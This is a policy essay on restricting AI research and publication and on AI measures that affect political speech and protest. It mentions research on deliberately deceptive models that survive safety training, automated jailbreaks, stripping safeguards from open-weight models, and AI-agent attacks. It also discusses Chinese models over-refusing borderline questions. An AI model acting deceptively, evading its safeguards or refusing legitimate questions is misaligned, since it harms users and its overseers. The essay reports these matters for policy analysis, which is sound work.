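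Officials can also restrict access to a running service. Blocking one group of hackers affects almost no research, but the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models covered even the company's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Outside testers of closed models can't do their work without remote access.

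A control on methods covers papers, code, talks and teaching. It reaches much further, because the technique that makes a model better at planning a cyberattack may also make it better at planning a drug trial. It is also the hardest control to enforce, because separate teams often have the same idea within months of each other.

Controls on experiments forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a certain size, but leave people free to write about them. Small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs, and some of the most alarming ones are safety research. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave deceptively and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

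Finally, officials can control people, by licensing researchers, monitoring their jobs or excluding some nationalities. This affects everything a person works on, however harmless.

### Nuclear secrets and patents

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless officials decide that publication is safe. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, whereas ordinary classification starts when an official marks a document as secret. A private citizen who has never seen a government file can therefore create Restricted Data by accident.

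In 1979 a political magazine, The Progressive, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the combined information was secret even if each piece was public. On 9 March a federal judge stopped publication. He accepted that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom, but thought that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

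The restraint lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day. The courts therefore never ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Nuclear secrecy did not necessarily fail. Most weapons research took place in government laboratories, whose staff accepted secrecy as part of the job. A reader who understood Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a weapon. Governments can similarly restrict the training of frontier models by controlling AI chips. But someone who reads how to remove the safeguards from an existing open-weight model may need only a rented server to do it.

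Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor may not disclose the invention without permission, but can claim compensation.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 such orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, agencies imposed 674 orders and lifted 81. More than half of the new orders came in 2024. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, after 102 new orders and 30 removals. The site is obscure, but its figures fit the official total for 2024.

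A secrecy order lasts a year at most, but the agency that requested it can have it renewed, and most orders are renewed year after year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). Most cover inventions that the government helped pay for (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), and secrecy is easier to defend in those cases. But from 2020 to 2023, 76 of the 318 new orders applied to private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists calls these orders "constitutionally suspect" because they restrain the speech of people who owe the government nothing.

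Patent secrecy would not stop much AI research, because researchers can publish without applying for a patent. It is more useful as a warning about renewing restrictions, because nobody outside the agency can argue that a secret invention has become harmless.

### The attempt to control cryptography

Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. Then academics at Stanford and MIT published methods that let strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it couldn't break. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that discussing such work at international conferences might violate arms export rules. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but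 lifted the order within months after protests.

Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that the export rules could not constitutionally require private researchers to get permission to publish their own ideas on cryptography. The NSA turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

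Many researchers cooperated, and most papers seem to have come out unchanged. The arrangement's weakness became obvious in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox to withhold a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Copies had already gone to reviewers, and an activist who obtained one posted it on the internet.

Software remained under export control. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but required a licence for a disk with the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had asked whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him in 1993 that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

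Bernstein won in the trial court. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one, that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before that hearing took place, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the case set no binding precedent for other researchers.

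Unlike nuclear secrecy, the controls on cryptography tried to hold back knowledge that people could use on ordinary computers. They probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in commercial products, which may have helped the NSA for some years. They also did lasting damage, because American companies built deliberately weak encryption into their products so they could sell them abroad. In 2015, about 15 years after the government had given up these rules, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, so attackers could break supposedly secure connections.

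### Pauses on biological research

Biologists have several times stopped a whole line of experiments while they or officials worked out rules for it.

| Pause | Who imposed it | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | Scientists, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months |
| Making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible | Scientists, voluntarily | 20 January 2012 to 23 January 2013 | 1 year |
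| Making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | US government, through its funding | 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017 | 3 years and 2 months |
| "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | US president, through federal funding | From 5 May 2025, with no end date | Nearly 8 months by the end of 2025 |

Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request worked without a law because only a few laboratories could do the experiments and most of the scientists in them knew each other. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists replaced the pause with guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. They kept some bans, for example on cloning DNA from highly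 dangerous pathogens. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and loosened them within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

By 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. That December an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such research, which lasted a year. The board reversed its recommendation in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full by June.

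One reason was that nobody had a workable way to send the omitted details only to the public-health scientists who needed them. The Dutch government instead required an export licence for the Rotterdam paper, and the lead scientist obtained one under protest. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether a scientific paper can be an export.

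The 2014 funding pause showed that a definition can easily cover the wrong work. It stopped 21 projects, some of which were adapting the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and drugs. The National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten of the 21. Officials lifted the pause once they had a new system for reviewing proposed experiments.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, to last until the White House completed a new policy, which the order required within 120 days. In July the NIH told researchers to suspend dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September without a policy, and researchers were still waiting at the end of the year. The suspension ends only when officials finish the policy, so their delay prolongs it without penalty to them.

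Nobody knows whether any of these pauses prevented an outbreak. They show that funders can stop research quickly and that scientists will accept a pause when the danger is specific and they help write the rules. Funding would give the government much less control over AI, because private companies pay for most frontier research.

### Directive 189 and foreign researchers

Federal agencies paid for much of the H5N1 research, but it was unclassified, so officials could only ask the journals to cut details from the papers. The limit came from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985 after a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, the government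 should classify such research if national security requires controlling it. Officials may not otherwise restrict the work or its publication, except as a statute provides.

The agency is supposed to decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant. A university can then refuse the grant, or move the project to a secure building with cleared staff. This is much fairer than telling a student after four years of work that she can't publish her thesis. The rule also discourages vague labels such as "sensitive", which restrict research without the procedures that come with classification. But it leaves officials few options when a project unexpectedly produces something dangerous.

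The Directive gives AI companies little protection, because most of their research is private. Its exception for statutes also allows export controls. The law treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Sharing it with permanent residents and refugees is exempt.

Export rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but not everything they need to do the research. Suppose a company gives a university team confidential training code that is under export control. A doctoral student from China can read the team's published paper and work on its results, but may need a licence to open the code. If the team lets the company veto publication, the results may lose the exclusion too.

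People on temporary visas earn more than half of the computer science doctorates awarded by American universities, so a broad deemed-export rule could split many research groups by nationality. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. The same exemption is a good default for AI research. An official who has evidence that an employee is passing secrets to a foreign government can act against that person without excluding everyone of the same nationality.

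### The draft treaty

The MIRI draft combines a limit on computing power with a limit on research. Countries would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that several existing models exceed, and would have to approve and monitor training above 10²². They would also restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
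- training methods that work outside monitored data centres or evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would class each restricted activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". Officials would monitor controlled activities, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Each country would set penalties severe enough to deter it. The draft encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and robotics.

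Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They think this one is necessary because better methods would undermine the limits on computing power. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take n years to fall to 10²², where

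3ⁿ = 100, so n = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2

After about four years, then, anyone could train today's forbidden model without approval. A single discovery can shorten that period. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. The authors also fear that progress would eventually make home computers dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

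For the 100-fold gap between the two limits to last 20 years, the research ban would have to hold progress to about 26% a year (100^(1/20) ≈ 1.26), compared with 200% now. That total includes progress from secret work, research in countries outside the treaty and permitted work on applications. The coalition could lower its limits as methods improved, but would then have to monitor more and more people. The proposal therefore depends on the ban being almost completely effective, whereas a rule against one dangerous paper can be worth having even if it delays the paper by only a few months.

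Enforcement would include interviews with researchers, records of their employment and auditors inside some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The number of people officials watched would depend on how they interpreted research "adjacent" to the forbidden kind. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. A Chinese scientist who had moved abroad to escape the Chinese government would have good reason to fear such an interview.

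The authors concede that people could misuse parts of the treaty for authoritarian purposes, but argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be much worse. They suggest narrow authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. But the technical body could redefine restricted research as conditions changed, so a legal project could become a crime within months unless new definitions applied only to work begun after their publication.

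The draft treaty could also hamper research on making AI safe. It does not ban this research, but safety research is hard to separate from the advances the treaty forbids. For example, safety researchers helped develop a technique in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The technique made models easier to control but also much more useful, which helped start the commercial boom. Under the draft, officials might reasonably have called it either safety research or a forbidden advance.

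Restrictions would also reduce outside scrutiny. In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon published a method, with code, for generating jailbreaks automatically, after warning the affected companies. Attackers could use it, but the public also learned that the models' safeguards were far weaker than they looked. If only companies and governments may study such weaknesses, legislators will have to take their word for how safe a model is.

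The strongest reason for restriction is that nobody can take back a method once it is published. A government that wrongly delays a harmless paper can release it later, though the delay does some harm, but it can't undo the publication of a paper that enables an attack with no defence. This is a good argument for withholding instructions for a specific attack. It is a much weaker argument for restricting a whole field, because wrongly delaying thousands of papers also holds back the defences they would have made possible.

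### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer, but does not stop development.

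The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. In Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it first covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. By the time the bill was introduced, its sponsors were describing a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The later wording is considerably narrower, since current models arguably already match people on a broad range of tasks.

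Another part of the bill would still cover existing technology. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI in use today has such characteristics. So would models trained to be deceptive for research on deception. Drafters could avoid banning that research by exempting sealed experiments and prohibiting only the deployment of such systems.

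This uncertainty matters because the penalties are severe. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but AI developers, unlike people who build nuclear weapons, often discover what they have made only after making it. It would be easier to justify heavy penalties for people who knowingly break a clear limit, such as the one on computing power, and lighter penalties for people who misjudge what a model can do.

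Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). They may know things about the danger that outsiders don't. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. His distinction makes sense because later evidence can end a pause, whereas Congress would have to act again to end a permanent ban. But the bill's pause has the same flaw as the 2025 order on virus research. It lasts until officials finish writing rules, and an expiry date would give them a reason to finish.

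### Limits on open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights gives up more control than publishing a paper, since users don't have to reproduce anything. They can also remove the model's safeguards, as researchers did in 2023 with one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

A ban would hurt university researchers, small companies and anyone who wants to check a developer's claims independently. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that superintelligence would be safest if everybody had it, according to Gizmodo. That might work for dangers where defenders benefit as much as attackers, but it is a poor answer to biological weapons, because one person may be able to start an epidemic that millions of well-equipped people can't stop.

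The case for restricting a release depends on how much it adds to what people can already do with other models, books and search engines. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 are a reason to revisit that conclusion, but the attack on Hugging Face is not evidence about open weights, because it came from OpenAI agents running on OpenAI's own systems. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

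A national ban can't stop foreign developers from releasing models. If a comparable foreign model is already available, the ban burdens domestic researchers with almost no benefit. But if a restricted model is well ahead of everything public, even a few months' delay may give companies time to fix the flaws it could exploit. Officials should therefore compare each model with the best public alternative rather than rely on a fixed level of computing power.

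### Whether code and weights are speech

In the United States, whether these measures are lawful depends partly on whether they restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. A scientific paper is protected even if its subject is dangerous, though the protection isn't absolute. Courts have mostly treated source code as speech too. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

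The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected speech. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard, which required a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and an order that did not burden much more speech than necessary.

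No appeals court has clearly decided how this applies to model weights. Weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read as an argument, and their main use is to make a computer do something, so they look more like the DVD program, or even a machine, than an essay. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can examine and build on them, and the First Amendment protects much information that people can understand only with instruments. Both arguments seem reasonable to me in outline, but a court could well distinguish between a university that publishes weights for study and a company that sells access to them.

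Whether a model's output is protected speech is a separate question. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

Drafters have to act before the courts settle this, so it is prudent to assume that papers have full protection, source code has substantial protection and weights may have some. A measure that forbids running a dangerous system is easier to defend in court than one that forbids describing it. A treaty wouldn't avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

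### A procedure for a narrow restriction

Suppose a university team finds a cheap way to retrain an open-weight model to attack a controller used in water-treatment plants. The team plans to publish a paper, the training examples and the retrained weights. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law that lets an agency delay the release of dangerous technical information. The case and its numbers are invented.

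An agency that restricts AI research or publication should name the harmful information specifically enough for researchers to tell whether their own work is covered. For example, it should name "training examples that contain working attacks on this controller" rather than "advanced cyber capabilities." It should also state who could use the information, what harm they could do with it, and why they couldn't do that harm without it.

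**Before going to court, the government should have to show that the information is not already public.** Independent experts would search the literature, including foreign publications, and give a second team only the public material. If that team reproduces the attack within five days, a restriction would mostly keep the information from people who obey the law. In its case against *The Progressive*, the government discovered halfway through that other people knew the secret.

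**Choose the least restrictive control.** The agency considers each part of the release separately:

| Part of the release | Value to an attacker | Value to other people | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finding that the attack works, with test results | Low | High, because it warns water companies | Publish now |
| A general account of the retraining method | Moderate | High, because developers can design defences | Publish after 30 days |
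| Training examples with working attacks | High | Moderate, mainly for checking the results | Share with qualified laboratories for 90 days, then publish |
| The retrained weights | Very high | Moderate | Let researchers test them on a secure server for 90 days, then decide again |

The restrictions should exempt safety and academic work. Researchers may reproduce the attack in a sealed laboratory, build defences, review the paper and teach the general method. They must notify the agency but don't need a licence, and their nationality doesn't matter unless the agency has evidence about a particular person. The exemption can't depend on approval from the company whose model they are criticising, and it should cover independent researchers who can meet the security requirements.

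A team whose research or publication is restricted should be able to challenge the decision in front of a judge immediately, with help from technical experts who have no stake in the result. The government should have to prove its case, and the restriction should lapse if the judge hasn't ruled within 14 days. The team should be allowed to tell the public that the restriction exists, so that other people can question it.

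**The delay should have an end date.** It ends after 90 days, or sooner if the manufacturer has repaired the controller. Security researchers commonly give companies about this long to fix a flaw before publishing it. A short delay is also more likely to work. If there is a 50% chance each year that somebody else publishes the same attack, it has about an 84% chance of staying secret for 90 days but only a 12.5% chance over three years.

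This procedure suits flaws that someone can repair. It would not be enough for a recipe for a pathogen with no vaccine, because the recipe would be as dangerous on day 91 as on day 1. A legislature might justify a longer restriction for such information, closer to Restricted Data, if it kept the category very small and made officials prove at each renewal that the information was still dangerous and unknown.

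## Protecting speech and protest from AI safety measures

The invented procedure for the water-plant attack delays a small amount of technical information for 90 days. Other AI measures affect political speech, and they can do so in three ways:

- rules on what AI models may say
- rules on what people may publish with the help of AI
- surveillance or punishment of people for what they say about AI

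Measures that affect speech differ in how easily people can object to them. If a state fines someone for a video, that person knows and can go to court. People who use a censored model may never learn what it would otherwise have told them, and people whose posts the police collect usually don't know it's happening.

### China's rules on what models may say

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models may not produce content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article forbids promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, so one list covers both criticism of the political system and material that most governments restrict. A provider whose service could influence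 public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A national standard explains how to test a model. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese word *ānquán* in its title can mean either "safety" or "security", according to a translator's note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, an English version of an earlier draft. Someone who reads that China has safety requirements for AI therefore needs to look at the list of risks. There are 31, in five groups:

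- violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy (7)
- failures in specialised services, such as inaccurate medical answers (2)

The provider must write one bank of test questions that the model should refuse and another of legitimate questions that it should answer, then draw samples from them. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website on AI compliance, gives the current standard's figures for these two tests. The figures for the third test come from the standard's February 2024 predecessor, which CSET also translated, under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.

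| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Questions in the sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Legitimate questions | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Questions on all 31 risks (2024 figures) | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |

Providers also keep a list of forbidden keywords for the 17 political and discrimination risks, and update it weekly.

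The limit on refusing legitimate questions is sensible, because a model that refused to discuss politics at all would fail the test. But the limit still allows many mistakes. Suppose users ask a model 100,000 questions about Chinese politics, and the rules forbid answering 10,000 of them. A model that barely met both refusal standards would correctly refuse 9,500 questions and wrongly refuse 4,500, so nearly a third of its refusals would be errors by the government's own standard. The provider also chooses the legitimate questions for the test, so it can pick ones its model is unlikely to refuse.

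*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), which used 2,303 questions, found that models achieved high compliance by refusing ambiguous or borderline questions. Companies have a reason to prefer this, since they could lose their registration over a forbidden answer, while a user who gets an unnecessary refusal will probably ask something else. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) rightly cautions that a high refusal rate alone is weak evidence of political control. A model may refuse readily on every subject, so researchers have to compare which political questions it refuses.

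*GB/T 45654-2025*, a sales page for the standard, notes that it is officially only "recommended". But the Interim Measures are binding, and the standard supplies the practical detail for them, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which was written about an earlier draft. A company that needs the regulator's approval can't safely treat that detail as optional.

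### American pressure over ideological bias

The US government has also objected to the political content of models, but with much weaker legal tools. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for shutting the system down.

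A government may reasonably want accurate and impartial software, and the order acknowledges that officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 mostly asked suppliers for documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. However, the order's main example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it gives no comparable example from the political right. An official could apply a neutral-sounding term in a partisan way. A large developer may also change its model for everyone to avoid the cost of maintaining a separate government version.

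The Supreme Court has put some limits on such conditions. In 2013 it ruled that the government couldn't require health organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify the answers it wants from software it buys but would have trouble justifying a condition on the products the company sells to other customers. Cancelling contracts to punish a company for its public statements would raise the separate problem of retaliation.

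In December 2025 Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how its law applies to AI. The commission was to explain when that law overrides state laws that require developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state that forces a model to give less accurate answers, for example to prevent discrimination, may be forcing the company to deceive its customers. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads the law, but it doesn't bind the courts.

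Deception law applies to some cases of political bias, such as when a company misleads customers by advertising a neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to favour one party. Openly selling a conservative or progressive chatbot isn't deceptive, and the law gives the FTC no general power to decide which political opinions are true.

Missouri's attorney general tested those limits in July 2025 by demanding documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. The ranking was an opinion, so his legal theory was weak. But a company may still change its model to avoid such a demand, so private requests from officials need scrutiny too.

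| Measure | Who has to comply | What happens if a company refuses | Can it still offer the model to the public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's content rules | Every provider of a public service in mainland China | Officials can refuse registration or suspend the service | No |
| US procurement order | Companies that want federal contracts | It loses the contract and may have to pay costs | Yes |
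| US law on deception | Companies that mislead consumers | The FTC can investigate, order changes and seek penalties in some cases | Yes, once it stops misleading them |

These differences matter more than the similar language about bias and values. An American company that refuses the government's terms loses one customer, though a very important one for some companies, while a company that refused in China would lose the whole public market.

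### California's laws on election deepfakes

California tried to regulate what people publish with AI before elections. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of her voice to mock her. Governor Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Kohls sued immediately. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the social network X later joined the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

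The first law, AB 2839, prohibited people from distributing deceptive election material if they knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and fakes about election officials and voting equipment. The ban applied during the 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. Parody was legal only if it carried a label at least as large as any other text in it. Candidates, election officials and anyone who received the material could sue.

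The second law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove certain deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and to label others.

Federal judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The law was content-based, meaning it restricted speech because of its subject or message, so it had to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive effective means. He found that California had gone well beyond defamation, because a video could be illegal if it was merely likely to hurt a candidate's chances. The state could have relied more on existing laws against defamation or fraud, or on people answering false claims. The required label would also have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video, leaving no room for the parody.

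The judge ruled against AB 2655 on a different ground: it conflicted with a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Because that statute overrides conflicting state laws, he didn't decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

California was defending a real interest. Its legislature had described a fake recording of an official admitting that voting machines were insecure, and a fake call from the governor telling millions of people that their polling place had moved. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the primary. Rebutting a false claim works poorly if voters hear it on election morning and the rebuttal arrives that evening.

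The interest supports a much narrower law than California's. A ban on knowingly giving voters false information about when, where or how to vote would cover the call about polling places but not Kohls's parody. It also would not cover a convincing fake, released two days before the vote, of a candidate taking a bribe. Defamation law does cover that, but a court may award damages long after the wrong candidate has taken office. A legislature could give judges a fast procedure for such cases, but it would still have to accept that some lies will succeed. As a trial court decision, *Kohls v. Bonta* doesn't bind other courts, but drafters elsewhere should expect similar objections.

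### Police monitoring of AI critics

Some police documents about opponents of AI concern protecting data centres and companies from people, whereas most AI safety measures are justified as protecting people from AI.

In May 2026 the magazine WIRED published a report by Daniel Boguslaw on the documents. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, WIRED had obtained more than 1,000 pages from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) adds that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" did not seem to appear in any public FBI or Homeland Security document. Both articles and heise online's *Internal documents* retell WIRED's findings, so they don't independently confirm them.

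A New York counterterrorism bureau predicted in one document that disruption from AI over the next five years might lead to large protests, which might then turn into unrest and violence. A centre in northern Virginia listed "observation" and "photography" of AI data centres as suspicious activities. A journalist, a neighbour or a local campaigner might photograph a data centre, as might somebody planning an attack. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that such reports are often vague and let officers see what they want to see.

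The evidence from Philadelphia is better because another news organisation obtained and published the document. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a bulletin from a fusion centre inside the city's police department. Its analysts wrote in December 2025 that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres, and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. Their evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to the anti-machine movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

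The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could be targeted* (2026) describes a police bulletin about possible attacks on data centres. The analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat but acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack a data centre near Philadelphia. The article reports that some social media users had discussed visiting data centres with explosives. The newspaper couldn't independently verify the bulletin. A police spokesman declined to discuss it but defended the work of the analysts' centre in general, saying that officers study public information to identify threats and share what they find, and that they don't treat protected speech as a crime.

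These reasons deserve weight because some of the danger is real. Members of the Zizians, a small group with radical views about AI among other things, face charges over several killings, though none of the killings was an attack on an AI company. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat it linked to a former member of the protest group Stop AI. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, an academic network that studies extremism, raises a similar concern about online rhetoric. Police would be negligent if they ignored a post about taking explosives to a data centre.

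The mistake is to treat everyone who protests as part of the same threat. A police force could distinguish the cases like this:

| What someone does | Reasonable response |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks a person or building | Criminal investigation |
| Threatens someone, or describes a plan with a target or weapon | Investigate that person |
| Writes that data centres should burn, with no sign of a plan | Check for a real threat, then delete the record |
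| Blocks a gate or trespasses at a protest | Ordinary charges for that offence |
| Marches, speaks at a council meeting, posts a meme or takes photographs from the street | No intelligence file |

Opposition to data centres is also nearly useless for finding attackers, because it is so common. An Ipsos poll found that 64% of Americans opposed building data centres rapidly. If police treated opposition as a warning sign, they would flag well over 100 million people.

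A federal regulation already bars intelligence systems that receive certain federal funds from keeping information about a person's or group's political views, unless the information relates directly to criminal conduct and police reasonably suspect the person or group of involvement. The rule may not cover bulletins that name nobody or reports of suspicious activity that officers haven't yet assessed. Courts offer limited help. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the people who sued hadn't shown that the monitoring had caused them specific harm.

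Monitoring can still discourage lawful behaviour. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after the Snowden disclosures. Sledge and Biddle report that Pennsylvania's governor apologised in 2010 because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

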